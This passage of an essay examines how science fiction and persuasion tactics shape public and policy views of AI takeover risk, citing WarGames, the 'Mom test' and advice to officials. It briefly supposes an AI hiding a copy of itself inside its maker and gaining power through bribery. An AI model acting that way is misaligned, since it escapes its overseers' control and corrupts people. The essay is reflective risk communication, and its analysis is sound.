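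A danger's resemblance to fiction is weak evidence about whether it is real, because writers have imagined almost everything. In 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story about a uranium bomb accurate enough that American security officers questioned its author. The same magazine printed plenty of stories about telepathy. Suppose novelists have covered 90% of the dangers that turn out to be imaginary and 80% of those that turn out to be real. Someone who gives a danger a 10% chance of being real should then lower that estimate only to about 9% on learning that it has appeared in a novel.

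Fiction does more harm by shaping which signs of danger people look for. A film needs a visible enemy and a fight that the heroes might win, so its machines carry guns. A film about an AI that gives a company excellent advice for twenty years would draw few viewers. People who grew up on films about armed machines might take the absence of killer robots as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The science fiction label fits the industry's hopes as well as the fears. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI a science-fictional idea because companies are trying to build something that we don't really understand even in humans. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, reports that a week before Vance's remarks, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would now call AI "super intelligence". Merchant thinks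 the story of an all-powerful AI mainly helps OpenAI and Anthropic make money. That is a good reason to want evidence from people who don't work there, but a warning can be true even if companies profit from it.

### Choosing a story people will believe

Advocates give one another conflicting advice on how to persuade sceptics. Some say that people think in stories and that an abstract argument will never move them. Their favourite example is Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. After watching it in June 1983, Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought, and the following year Reagan signed an order on computer security. But the film only prompted the question, which the general could answer by asking people who knew the computers.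 He could not have found out in a week whether a superintelligence would beat us.

Others recommend the "Mom test", which means using only steps that an ordinary listener would find plausible at once. In a short conversation, an argument that sounds sensible from the start works better than one that sounds mad but holds up on reflection. A related tip is to begin with human greed, carelessness or fear of falling behind. People who would dismiss the idea of a machine with ambitions can easily believe that a company would put a machine in charge of a factory to save money.

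The person who ran the Twitter polls came to doubt his approach of limiting the AI to ordinary means. He had done this to show how little it needed, but he worried that listeners would conclude it had nothing else and might then picture a film in which the underdogs win.

Steckler advises advocates to leave out dramatic takeover scenarios when they talk to officials and soldiers, who are likely to dismiss them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* likewise describes policymakers as inclined to think such concerns overblown. Steckler would rather talk about badly controlled AI in the armed forces today, and the scare between the United States and China that Biddle wrote about is an obvious example. He argues that many of the remedies would also reduce the more distant dangers. He knows the audience and his advice is sensible, but it is incomplete. A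 rule that a human must approve every drone strike would do nothing about an AI that had hidden a copy of itself inside the company that made it, so somebody still has to explain to officials why they should look there.

None of the studies compares these approaches. Researchers could compare them fairly cheaply by giving each version to a different group and asking people a month later how worried they were and how well they understood the arguments on each side. An approach that raised alarm without improving understanding would be a poor choice even for an advocate, because the next speaker could undo the alarm just as easily.

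A story chosen because it is believable can still show that a takeover is possible, since that takes only one workable route. But it is a poor guide to which route is likely. An advocate who tells twenty people twenty stories and keeps the one they all take seriously has learned what his listeners find believable, not what an AI would do. Britain made a similar mistake before 2020, when it planned for influenza, the pandemic that everyone found easiest to imagine. Its large stock of flu drugs did nothing against Covid, and the official inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

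Greed and carelessness probably belong in the story on their merits, since people removed the safeguards before the July break-in and ignored several warnings. The problem arises when an advocate privately expects an engineered disease or an unknown technology but talks about bribery because listeners accept it more easily. If a listener shows that the bribery wouldn't work, the advocate will be just as worried as before, and the listener may reasonably conclude that the story was never the real reason for the worry. It would be more honest to present the story as one route among many and say which parts are there because they are easy to follow.
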